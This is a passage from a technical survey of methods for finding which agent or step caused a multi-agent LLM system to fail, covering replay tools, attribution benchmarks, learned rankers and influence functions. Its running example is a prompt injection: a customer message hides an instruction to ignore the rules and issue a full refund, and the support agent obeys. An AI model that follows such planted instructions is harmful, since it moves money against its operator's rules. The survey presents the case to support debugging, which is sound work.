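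### Asking a model to imagine the removal

An analyst can ask a language model what would have happened without one of a team's agents, instead of running the team again without it. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this for debates in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own. After the debate, the method prompts each remaining agent to reconsider the question while disregarding one named agent. By the paper's formulas, the tokens needed for a new debate grow with the number of rounds and the square of the number of agents, while those needed for the extra prompts grow only with the number of agents.

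The agents have already read the answer they are supposed to disregard, and they may repeat it in their later answers. Cui and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 and a weaker model on mathematics, general knowledge and biographies. Real and imagined removals of a strong agent moved the group's accuracy in the same direction in six of nine comparisons. In one of the exceptions, a mathematics debate with three agents, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.7% after the real removal but rose to 81.1% after the imagined one.

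Lu and colleagues tested a broader version in which a separate model judged whether the team would still succeed without certain agents. They then ran the team without those agents. On PlanCraft, the judge was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, compared with about half for random guessing. Most of its errors were predictions of success for teams that failed. A judge with this bias would tend to underestimate how much the team needs an agent.

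A stronger judge didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than GPT-5-mini did, and the results were no more consistent when the judge followed a detailed marking scheme, revised its own prediction or took a majority vote. Some of the disagreement comes from ordinary variation between runs, but two sets of real removals on PlanCraft still correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with real removals at −0.08 to 0.74, depending on how the team was organised.

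The judges did well when the answer was obvious from the agents' roles. In programming teams whose members worked separately, the judges recognised that a group without the code-writing agent would almost always fail. When the agents could communicate, the judges often expected such groups to succeed.

Imagined removal is attractive because it can be cheaper than real removal. Judging every possible group on PlanCraft cost $27, compared with $705 for running them. *Agent That Matters*, an earlier version of the research, also found imagined removal unreliable in a software-writing system called MetaGPT, but there it used more tokens than real removal. An imagined result is best treated as a guess about which agents to test, and a developer should run the real team before relying on it.

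### The medical audit

The choice of metric had its clearest effect in Lu and colleagues' audit of *MDTeamGPT* (2025), a medical consultation system. A primary care doctor agent reads the patient's case and assigns it to specialists, such as a radiologist or a paediatrician. The specialists discuss the case for up to six rounds, while a lead physician agent summarises where they agree and differ. If they still disagree, the majority decides. A safety reviewer then checks the recommendation for harmful or unethical advice, and another reviewer saves the doctors' reasoning for later cases.

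All the agents originally ran on GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues switched one role at a time to Qwen 3.5, a 27-billion-parameter model, without changing the role's instructions. They measured diagnostic accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For ethics, they used 100 multiple-choice and 100 open questions, and a language model compared the open answers with reference answers.

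The agents rank in nearly opposite orders on the two metrics. Switching the specialists' model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 percentage points, the largest improvement for any role. The safety reviewer was an exception, since switching its model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

Lu and colleagues then looked for roles where GPT-5-mini lowered the ethics score without adding much to accuracy. They chose the specialists, the primary care doctor who assigns the cases, and the reviewer who saves the reasoning. Switching all three to Qwen raised the ethics score by 4 points and preserved diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points and slightly reduced accuracy, so the team still needed those roles, but with a different model.

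The improvement is small and needs confirmation. If every ethics question counts equally, 4 points is eight answers out of 200, and the 1-point fall in accuracy is a single answer. Switching all three roles also gained less than switching the specialists alone, which may be because the effects partly cancel out or may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, adding up the one-at-a-time results would have overestimated the gain. The audit is stronger evidence that the two rankings differ than that this combination of models is the right one.

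A ranking by diagnostic accuracy alone would have made the specialists' model look like an asset and missed its effect on ethics. An influence ranking reveals a harm only if its metric measures that harm. An anomaly detector might also miss this harm, because the specialists used the same model in every consultation and their usual behaviour would have been part of the detector's baseline. Lu and colleagues didn't test a detector, so this is only a plausible inference.

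The same applies to the invoice pipeline. If the email agent leaked customers' data without affecting any payment decision, a ranking by the probability of approval would put that agent near the bottom. A developer can count leaks in the re-runs already made for the approval ranking, which takes little extra work. Other harms show up only in different tasks. The medical audit, for example, required a separate set of ethics questions, so every change of model meant another round of consultations.

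## Replaying a failed refund run step by step

The medical audit compared agents over hundreds of questions. After a single bad run, a developer needs to find the decision in that run that led to the bad outcome. Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, goes back to a step, lets the agent decide again and checks whether the run still ends badly.

Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a customer's message with a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. A legitimate refund could have the same four steps, so a detector that compares runs with normal ones might not flag this one.

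### The decision comes before the harmful call

The call to the refund tool moved the money, but the agent's decision to issue the refund was already in its context when it made the call. A developer could prevent the harm at the call, for example by requiring a person's approval, but would have to look earlier in the run to find out why the agent tried to pay.

Shah says that the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it, but doesn't count how often this happens. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple test whose result is consistent with this. Always blaming the last step of a failed run, which is often where a wrong answer appears, matched the human label in only 5 of 218 failures in one collection and 1 of 126 in another.

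### Letting the agent decide again

To test one step, Causal Agent Replay does the following:

1. It restores the exact state before the step, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages.
2. It has the same model redraw the decision.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, making every later decision afresh.
4. It repeats this many times and scores each outcome with a function that the developer supplies.
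5. It compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

The tool also reports how often a replay reproduces the original action, since hosted models don't always repeat it. Shah prefers to score outcomes with fixed rules, because a model acting as judge would add random errors. In the refund run, a rule only has to check whether the agent called the refund tool.

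Redrawing is one of five interventions. This table gives an invented use for each:

| Intervention | Use in the refund run |
|---|---|
| Redraw the agent's action | Let the agent decide again whether to refund |
| Force an action | Make the agent refuse, and see whether it issues the refund later anyway |
| Replace a tool's result | Return an order that is too old for a refund |
| Edit the history | Delete the hidden instruction from the customer's message |
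| Change the model | Let another model take over from that step |

Redrawing works only if the agent sometimes decides differently. If it always obeyed the hidden instruction, every replay would end in a refund, and no step would seem to matter. But deleting the instruction would reveal its influence immediately. A developer looking for a harmful data source should therefore also edit messages and replace tool results.

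### Early steps get credit for later decisions

Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the agent decides to refund 40% of the time when it faces the hidden instruction afresh, and always carries out the decision. With 40 replays per step, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step redrawn | Share of replays with a refund | 95% interval | Fall from the original run |
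|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.40 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.60 |
| Decide to refund | 0.40 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.60 |
| Call the refund tool | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0 |

The look-up appears to matter as much as the decision, but only because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the table, that step is the decision, the last point at which deciding again could still prevent the refund. Shah's demonstration of the refund run also identified the decision step.

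The rule's result can change when the developer runs more replays. Suppose the agent backs out of the refund call 2% of the time. Forty replays would usually be too few to detect this, so the rule would correctly select the decision. With 2,000 replays, the effect would be clear, and the rule would select the call instead. Ignoring effects below a minimum size, such as 0.1, would avoid this.

Replaying a run takes many model calls, as CAIR does. One replay from each of the four steps takes about 10 model calls, so 40 replays from each step take about 400. At that rate, a run of 50 steps would need about 51,000. But a developer doesn't have to test every step, because once failure is certain at one step of the recorded run, it is certain at every later step. The developer can test the middle step, discard half of the run and repeat, which takes about six tests instead of 50.

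### When two steps cause a failure together

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes out only if the agent wrongly decides to pay and a later check wrongly approves the payment. Each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when sampled again, and both went wrong in the original run.

If the developer redraws one step and keeps the other mistake in place, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. These two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability only to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. The sum is larger than the total effect because adding the single-step effects counts part of the improvement twice.

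The Shapley value also includes the case in which the other step has already been redrawn. In that case, redrawing this step lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.09, an effect of 0.21. Averaging 0.7 and 0.21 gives each step a value of 0.455, and the two values add up to 0.91.

When the tool runs forward from each step, redrawing the decision also redraws the check, so the decision has a single-step effect of 0.91 and the check has one of 0.7. The latest-step rule would then attribute the failure to the check alone. This may be enough for a developer who wants one place to fix, since correcting either step prevents the failure, but it omits the decision, which is half of the explanation.

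Shah tested the Shapley estimator on a synthetic model with these probabilities and a third step that had no effect. The estimator assigned 0.44 to the first step, 0.45 to the second and about zero to the third, with a total of 0.909. It runs new replays each time it estimates a failure rate, because reusing old ones would make its confidence intervals too narrow. In another synthetic model, where only the middle of three steps mattered, the redrawing method identified that step.

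These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known, but Shah didn't measure how often the tool finds the right step in real agents' failures. The demonstrations used mock tools, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

### Asking a model to read the log

Most researchers have instead had a language model read the log and name the faulty step, which takes less computation than replaying the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual test, Who&When, a collection of 184 failed attempts at questions that mostly require web research. Agent teams designed by an algorithm produced 126 of them, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and four other agents, and some have as many as 130 steps.

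Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, judging this from the logs without replaying the runs.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. They tested each with and without the correct answer to the original question. These are the percentages of runs in which it found the exact step:

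| Method | Algorithm-designed, with answer | Algorithm-designed, without | Magentic-One, with answer | Magentic-One, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Reading everything at once was worse than guessing on the algorithm-designed teams, although it identified the right agent in about half of all runs. Later papers quote these results in different ways. Shah's figure of about 14% is the average of the four step-by-step results. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) quotes 25.5% and 8.8%, the best result for each kind of system, but only the first was obtained with the correct answer provided.

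### Current scores and causal graphs built from logs

Several newer methods turn the log into a graph before looking for the mistake. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which divides a run into subtasks and has a model write down what each one should have achieved. CHIEF then works backwards through the subtasks that fell short, checks whether each error started there or came from an earlier step, and excludes errors that the agents later corrected.

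In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model chooses how to divide the run and link its parts. Another model follows the links backwards, opening the original log when it needs details. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat an unsuccessful action. Its method narrows the run to at most four candidates, then asks a model which repair would have made the run succeed.

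*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) links steps mainly through handoffs between agents and through numbers or phrases that reappear. A model then chooses in one call. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this took an average of 10,700 tokens per run, fewer than giving the model the whole log. Luo and colleagues also reran older methods, including RAFFLES, which uses several rounds of analysis.

These are some of the highest scores for finding the exact step:

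| Method | Correct answer provided | Algorithm-designed | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | No | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| RAFFLES, rerun with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 47.6% | 36.2% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score among these recent papers across all 184 runs, 52.7%, using the model GLM-5.2. Its method also traces how errors pass from step to step. Removing those links from the final decision, while keeping the same candidate steps, lowered the score to 40.2%. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, the full method found only 17.2% of the mistakes.

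Newer models account for much of the progress since 2025. When Bakish and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the whole log at once, it found 46.4% of the mistakes in the algorithm-designed teams and 22.4% in Magentic-One. A better method can also help an older model, as Liao and colleagues showed with GPT-4o.

The layout of the log also affects scores. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on the algorithm-designed teams from 20.6% to 48.4%, without adding any information. Some of the low scores may therefore be due more to trouble reading the log than to trouble finding causes.

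Small differences between these scores mean little. Each Magentic-One run counts for 1.7 percentage points, so only two runs separate 29.3% from 32.8%. Scores can also change when other researchers rerun a method. Wang and colleagues reported 29.3% for CHIEF on Magentic-One. Bakish and colleagues got 19.0% with CHIEF's published code and a different model, and Luo and colleagues got 10.3% and 13.8% with two other models.

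Many of these methods are described as "causal", but the links in their graphs come from a model or a matching rule applied to the text. Nobody changes a step to see whether the outcome changes. In the last stage of Liao and colleagues' method, for example, a model only reasons about a hypothetical repair. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, predictions of what would happen if an agent were removed were often wrong.

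Model judges also tend to blame the place where a mistake becomes visible. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that the agents most often wrongly blamed did checking or retrieval late in the run, where earlier mistakes first show up. Those agents also caused many of the failures, which may explain part of the pattern.

### How much replay helps

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both fuller logs and replay. They estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records mainly what the agents wrote, can't be attributed reliably from agents' outputs alone. Their own collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with the full input to every step and software for running the systems again.

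For replay, a model first reads the log and proposes candidate steps. The method then restarts the system at those points and tests what would have happened with a change. All three of these results used the correct answers:

| Information available | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 17% |
| Full log | 30.3% |
| Full log and replay | 33.3% |

Recording the inputs and the system's configuration therefore helped much more than replay, which found only six more mistakes (73 instead of 67). One likely reason is that replay tested only steps the model had already proposed. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8% when the mistake was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third.

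These scores also depend on what counts as the decisive step. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses the error. Who&When treats the invented fact as decisive because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would save the run. Chen and colleagues choose the missed check because the run could still have recovered until then. Shah's rule would also pick the check if redrawing it sometimes catches the error. A method can therefore score badly on Who&When even if it correctly finds the last point where the agents could have avoided the failure.

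FAMAS, an earlier method, replays the whole task repeatedly and looks for actions that often occur in failed runs. According to Wang and colleagues, it found 41.4% of the mistakes in Magentic-One with the correct answers provided, more than any method in the table of recent scores. It found only 23.8% in the shorter runs, and used about 432,000 tokens per Magentic-One run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. Finding that an action often accompanies failure is also weaker evidence of a cause than changing that action and replaying the rest of the run.

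AgenTracer uses replay to create training data. It replaces an agent's action with a correct one and checks whether the run now succeeds. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting labels, together with deliberately inserted errors, to find mistakes from the log alone. Shah's redraws, by contrast, test whether the same agent might have done better without being given the correct action.

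Wang and colleagues report that the method's accuracy without the correct answers is 37.3% on the algorithm-designed teams and 20.7% on Magentic-One. Xia and colleagues ran the method with four other models and got at most 12% on the algorithm-designed teams. They argue that replay can give unstable results because changing one step also changes later prompts and tool results. Shah's latest-step rule addresses the same problem.

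Inserting errors is another way to get labels that don't depend on an expert's judgement. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. Duan and colleagues trained a small program to find these errors from the words in each step, and it picked the right step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs. When trained and tested on TraceElephant's natural failures, it picked the right step in only 27.1% of runs. Inserted errors are apparently much easier to find than the mistakes agents make by themselves.

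For a developer, a diagnosis is useful if acting on it fixes the system. DoVer, another replay method, tests this directly by editing the suspect message or plan and continuing the run to see whether the task now succeeds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their diagnoses lead to repairs that work.

In a related test, Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to improve the written instructions for agents that edit spreadsheets. Accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with their diagnoses than with the improvement program's own, depending on the model and the starting instructions. A method that misses nearly half of the labelled steps on Who&When can therefore still help agents avoid later failures.

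## Predicting which steps matter without replaying them

Measuring the effect of every event in a long run takes far more work than finding one decisive step. The number of replays is

events × interventions × repeats

Analyzing a 200-event run with three interventions per event and ten repeats of each takes 6,000 replays. Each replay starts at the changed event, so on average it repeats about half of the run, and the analysis takes about as much computation as 3,000 complete runs. Repeated halving takes much less, but it finds only the point where failure became certain.

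*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) tries to predict the results of replay instead. Its program, BranchPoint-Latent, learns from past replays which events tend to have large effects, then selects the five events in a new trace most worth replaying. In the example, testing only those five would take 150 replays.

### How the program ranks events

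BranchPoint-Latent works from the log and makes no calls to a language model:

1. It turns the trace into a graph. Each message, routing step, memory write, tool call or decision is a node, and the links show how the agents passed work along and which events led to others.
2. It computes 13 features for each event. They include the event's centrality, whether it is a bottleneck, whether its content persists in memory, how new it is, and signs of uncertainty or disagreement between agents. Some traces also contain signals from inside the model.
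3. It combines the features into a score using 400 small decision trees, each of which asks at most three questions in a row about the features.
4. It lists the five events with the highest scores.

The trees learn from a reference test that removes one event, replays the rest of the trace and calculates

effect = change in outcome + a × change in state + b × change in path

where a and b are fixed weights. An event can therefore have a large effect even if the final answer stays the same. The trees learn to predict each event's rank within its own trace, because a developer compares events from the same run.

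### Two evaluations that don't match

Branch Recall@5 is the share of the reference test's top five events that also appear among a method's five picks. A method that finds four of them scores 0.8. Cha and colleagues used 163,815 events from 37 groups of traces, which they call families. They reported the main results in two separate evaluations:

| Method | Replays per trace | First evaluation | Second evaluation, unseen families |
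|---|---|---|---|
| Last five events | 0 | 0.29 | Not reported |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.45 | Not reported |
| Centrality | 0 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Linear scorer | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Decision trees | 0 | Not reported | 0.93 |
| Active replay | 11.8 | 0.91 | Not reported |

The linear scorer uses the same 13 features but gives each a fixed weight. Active replay tests a pool of candidate events before choosing five.

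The decision trees clearly beat both centrality and the linear scorer in the second evaluation. They did better than the linear scorer on 28 of the 37 families and slightly worse on three. But the table doesn't show that the trees beat active replay, because centrality's score differs between the two evaluations even though its method did not change. The first evaluation lists an "upper bound" of 0.89, obtained by choosing events with the reference test itself, and the second evaluation's score of 0.93 would be impossible if that bound applied there. Cha and colleagues say that active replay is more accurate when a developer can run enough replays.

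Random choice scored 0.45, which is surprisingly high. In a trace with 200 events, five random picks would find on average only 2.5% of the top five, so probably either many of the traces were much shorter or the scoring was more generous than the definition implies. The reference test labelled about 42% of all events as high-effect, so these results don't show how well the trees would find five important events among 200.

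The novelty feature, which is close to what an anomaly detector measures, correlated negatively with the measured effect, as did uncertainty and disagreement. In these traces, an unusual event was therefore less likely than average to have a large effect.

### Tool calls with almost no centrality

Centrality did better than the linear scorer on 15 trace families, worse on 18 and equally well on four. Cha and colleagues tried to predict from a trace's structure which method to use, but this gave slightly worse results than always using the linear scorer.

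The linear scorer and the decision trees differed most on traces from MBPP, a collection of small Python programming tasks. In the held-out MBPP traces, the linear scorer found none of the top events, while the decision trees found all of them. Cha and colleagues explain that the decisive events in those traces were tool or internal-signal events with almost no centrality.

Fixed weights can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose a well-connected message has a centrality of 0.9 and a decisive tool call has a centrality of zero. If the scorer adds 0.3 points for being a tool call, the message still ranks higher, at 0.9 to 0.3. Adding 1 point would rank the tool call first, but it would also rank every routine look-up above the message. A decision tree can restrict the extra point to tool calls that meet another condition, such as having a result that later steps still rely on.

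But this may not fully explain the MBPP result. In the comparison by family, the linear scorer found all the top MBPP events and centrality found none. So a linear score can sometimes find these tool calls, perhaps when the scorer has trained on similar traces. Scores of exactly 0.00 and 1.00 also suggest that the decisive events looked much the same in every MBPP trace. Real tool calls vary more, so recall on them probably won't be perfect.

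### The replays behind "zero replay"

The "zero replay" program needs no replays once it is finished, but building it does. Labelling 163,815 events with one removal each takes about 164,000 replays, enough for active replay on almost 14,000 traces. Cha and colleagues could use one replay per event because their replays were deterministic. With agents that behave randomly, each label would need several replays.

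In the example with 200 events, labelling 100 runs in full would take 600,000 replays. If the program then cut the replays for each later run from 6,000 to 150, after 103 of those runs the developer would have saved more replays than the labelling took. A new model or tool might change which events matter, and the developer would then need new labels.

In *AGORA*, Zhang and Sun (2026) shortened long prompts by training a small model to predict whether removing a past step would change an agent's next action. This predictor takes about 2 milliseconds per step, but labeling its training data took about 172,000 model queries, eight for each of 21,523 pairs of a past step and a current situation. Each query stopped at the next action. Labels for the final outcome would take more computation because they would also require the rest of the run.

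Agents with the shortened prompts kept about 92% of their original performance, a modest improvement over the 85% kept with a simple rule that retained only the last two past steps. A simple rule like this is worth trying before paying for labels.

BranchPoint-Latent's labels also depend on the intervention used. A program trained on removals predicts the effect of a missing vendor record, but it may not predict the damage from a false one well. Cha and colleagues say that other interventions would require new calibration.

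### Live agents and human labels

Cha and colleagues made most of their replayable traces by converting question-answering, summarisation and coding datasets. They also tested six families of traces from a live agent running on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.55 for the learned scorer and 0.29 for centrality. On science questions, it was 0.51 for the scorer and 0.06 for centrality.

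These results are encouraging, but the live traces were a weak test of finding the top five. On one of the three tasks, every method that used no replay had perfect recall. On the other two, picking the last few events did about as well as the learned scorer. Active replay reached perfect recall with 7 to 11 replays per trace.

Who&When, the collection of failed runs with human labels, lacks many of the fields that BranchPoint-Latent needs. Cha and colleagues therefore trained a new set of decision trees on its labels, using simple features such as a step's position, length and novelty. They tested the trees on runs left out of the training. These are the shares of runs in which each method found the exact step:

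| Method | Algorithm-designed teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Decision trees | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% |

The trees took only seconds to train on an ordinary processor. But on Magentic-One they got 14 of 58 answers right, only slightly more than the 11 from always blaming the longest step. Newer language models have scored higher than the trees on both kinds of run.

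Training on a benchmark's own labels can make a low-compute method look better than it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a simple word classifier on runs with deliberately inserted errors. The classifier read each step separately, so it couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. It still found the error in all 311 runs of one agent, while GPT-4.1 found it in 59% after reading the whole run.

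On another benchmark, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Xu and Gao didn't audit the original Who&When, whose failures are natural, but their results are still a reason to test a trained ranker on a system that contributed no training data.

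AFANet, a small graph-based model, identifies the agents at fault and the types of error they made. Li, Bei and Lin (2026) report in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* that it matched or beat language models on benchmarks similar to its training data, and that further adjustment improved its results on a different benchmark.

### Documents that matter without containing the answer

A predictor that needs little compute can fail because its features describe the wrong thing. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention a party. A reader who saw only that passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent needs the name for its next search.

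The researchers removed 23,322 documents, one at a time, from an agent's searches for 1,000 questions and let the agent continue. They scored each removal by its effect on the answer, the next search and the number of turns. The correlation between this effect and the document's usefulness to a fresh reader was −0.026, practically zero. Standard search-relevance scores predicted the effect no better.

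The correlation may be low partly because both measurements were poor. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the fresh reader at all. Removing a document also improved the agent's answer slightly on average, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs accounted for some of the measured effects. Even so, the Lingle passage shows why a ranker needs to consider what the agent did next as well as the document's text.

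Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that names more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This is a promising clue to which steps matter, but using it requires knowing which documents are relevant, and a developer often doesn't know that during a live run.

### Spending a limited replay budget

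A developer can also use scores that take little compute to choose which steps to replay, then rely on the replay results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, do this while training coding agents. They choose up to four steps per run, favouring those where the model was uncertain and those that changed files or ran commands. At each step, the agent tries a different action and continues to the end. Comparing the final results shows whether the original action helped.

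Replay took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours used for training. The resulting agent solved 41.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training over the same elapsed time. In a smaller experiment, the advantage over ordinary training shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.4 when replay took twice as much compute, and disappeared when it took four times as much. Selective replay is therefore worthwhile only if restoring and continuing a run takes little enough compute.

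A developer who replays only the highest-scoring steps never learns whether the low-scoring ones mattered. PCCC-RL, a method Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, avoids this by giving every decision at least a 5% chance of replay. The average chance was about 14%. The method replays a decision more often when the prediction is likely to be wrong, the error would affect training and the replay takes little compute.

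For each selected decision, the method restores the agent's tools to their earlier state. It then runs the original action and an alternative, and lets the same model finish both. It combines the prediction with the replay result like this:

- **Without a replay:** estimate = prediction
- **With a replay:** estimate = prediction + (measured difference − prediction) / chance of replay

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, a replay would show a difference of 1, and the chance of replay is 10%. The estimate is 0.2 without a replay and 0.2 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2 with one. Its average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1, which is the correct value. Dividing the prediction's error, 0.8, by the chance of replay compensates for the times when no replay is run.

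Meng and colleagues tested the estimates on 2,000 simulated decisions whose exact values they could calculate:

| Estimate | Typical error | Rank correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.116 | 0.81 |
| Corrected, equal chance of replay | 0.065 | 0.95 |
| Corrected, selective replay | 0.067 | 0.94 |

Correction helped considerably, but selective replay was no better for estimating individual decisions than giving each decision an equal chance of being replayed. Selective replay did lower the error of the training update by 7%, which is the error the method aims to reduce.

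The figures in the table are averages over 256 repetitions of the whole procedure, and a single repetition is much noisier. In the invented example, an estimate of 8.2 would probably put the decision at the top of a ranking only because the method happened to replay it. Estimates this large also occurred in practice, and the most extreme 1% of decisions carried 26% of the total weight in a training update. A ranking of the steps in a single run should therefore use the measured difference itself and apply the correction only when averaging over many runs.

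Training with PCCC-RL raised the share of questions with both a correct answer and complete evidence to 56.7% on one set of questions, compared with 52.5% for a method that had the same access to replay but didn't use the correction. On a harder set, the shares were 36.8% and 33.0%. After a single training update, the benefit over a similar uncorrected method was too small to distinguish from zero.

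Selective replay used about twice as much computation as training without replay for the same number of ordinary training runs. At the largest amount of computation tested, giving every decision an equal chance of replay scored 39.5% on the harder questions, compared with 36.8% for selective replay.

A developer can use the same idea to check a ranker such as BranchPoint-Latent. In the run with 200 events, the developer could replay the five highest-ranked events and ten chosen at random from the rest. With three interventions per event and ten repeats of each, this would take 450 replays, compared with 6,000 for all 200 events. If the ranker overlooked a single event in one run, ten random checks would usually miss it, but 100 runs would provide 1,000 random checks, enough to estimate how often the ranker overlooks events with large effects.

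## Influence functions and the training data behind an agent

Replay can test anything an agent reads or does during a run, but it can't trace a habit the model learned in training back to the training data. Suppose the company in the invoice example fine-tuned its orchestrator (trained an existing model further) on 10,000 logs of past approvals. If clerks in some of those logs paid invoices without checking the account number, the orchestrator might learn to skip the check too. Removing documents from a run one by one wouldn't show which logs led the orchestrator to skip the check.

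Influence functions rank training examples by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if each one had been missing from its training data. Attribution methods that use traces instead rank what the agent read during a run. Influence functions require the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can therefore use them on data it collected for fine-tuning, but usually not on the original training data of a commercial model. If several agents share one fine-tuned model, a single bad training example can affect all of them.

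### The formula and a worked example

The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, which would take 10,000 retrainings for the invoice logs. Influence functions replace the retraining with an estimate:

change after removal ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the behaviour)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training loss)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, and the loss is the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient of the loss on the example shows how strongly that example pulls on each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the average loss curves. In directions where the loss curves only slightly, a small pull moves the weights a long way, and multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. The gradient of the behaviour then converts the movement of the weights into a change in, for example, the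 log-probability of approving an invoice. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies each entry of this gradient by the matching entry of the weight movement and adds up the results.

The derivation starts from a fully trained model, where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. If one example is given slightly more importance, ε, the weights shift until the sum is zero again. They shift at a rate of −H⁻¹ × that example's gradient per unit of ε. Each example starts with an importance of 1/n, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n.

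The smallest possible case is a model with one weight, which predicts the same value for the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 10. For the number 30, the gradient is 10 − 30 = −20. The Hessian is 1, and so is the gradient of the behaviour, because the behaviour is the prediction itself. The formula gives

(1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−20) = −4

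The remaining numbers have a mean of 5, so the true change is −5. The estimate is 20% too small because it uses the curvature from all five numbers when only four are left. It would be 20% too small whichever number was removed, so the ranking is correct. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be 0.1%.

Influence functions have more serious problems when applied to neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the derivation assumes the model has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. The usual corrections make the Hessian invertible but change what the formula estimates. The effect of removing one example also depends heavily on random variation between training runs. Measuring examples one at a time can also miss the effect of a group, as with overlapping documents.

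### Reducing the cost

Even a small language model can have 100 million weights. Each training example then has a gradient of 100 million numbers, and the Hessian has 10 quadrillion entries. Every practical method therefore simplifies the calculation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare several of these shortcuts with their own, RepT:

| Shortcut | How it reduces the work |
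|---|---|
| First-order methods, such as TracIn | Leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly, sometimes at several saved stages of training |
| Low-rank adapters, used by DataInf, LESS and LoGra | Compute gradients only for a small set of weights added during fine-tuning |
| Representation gradients, used by RepT | Use gradients of the model's internal signals at one layer instead of its weights |

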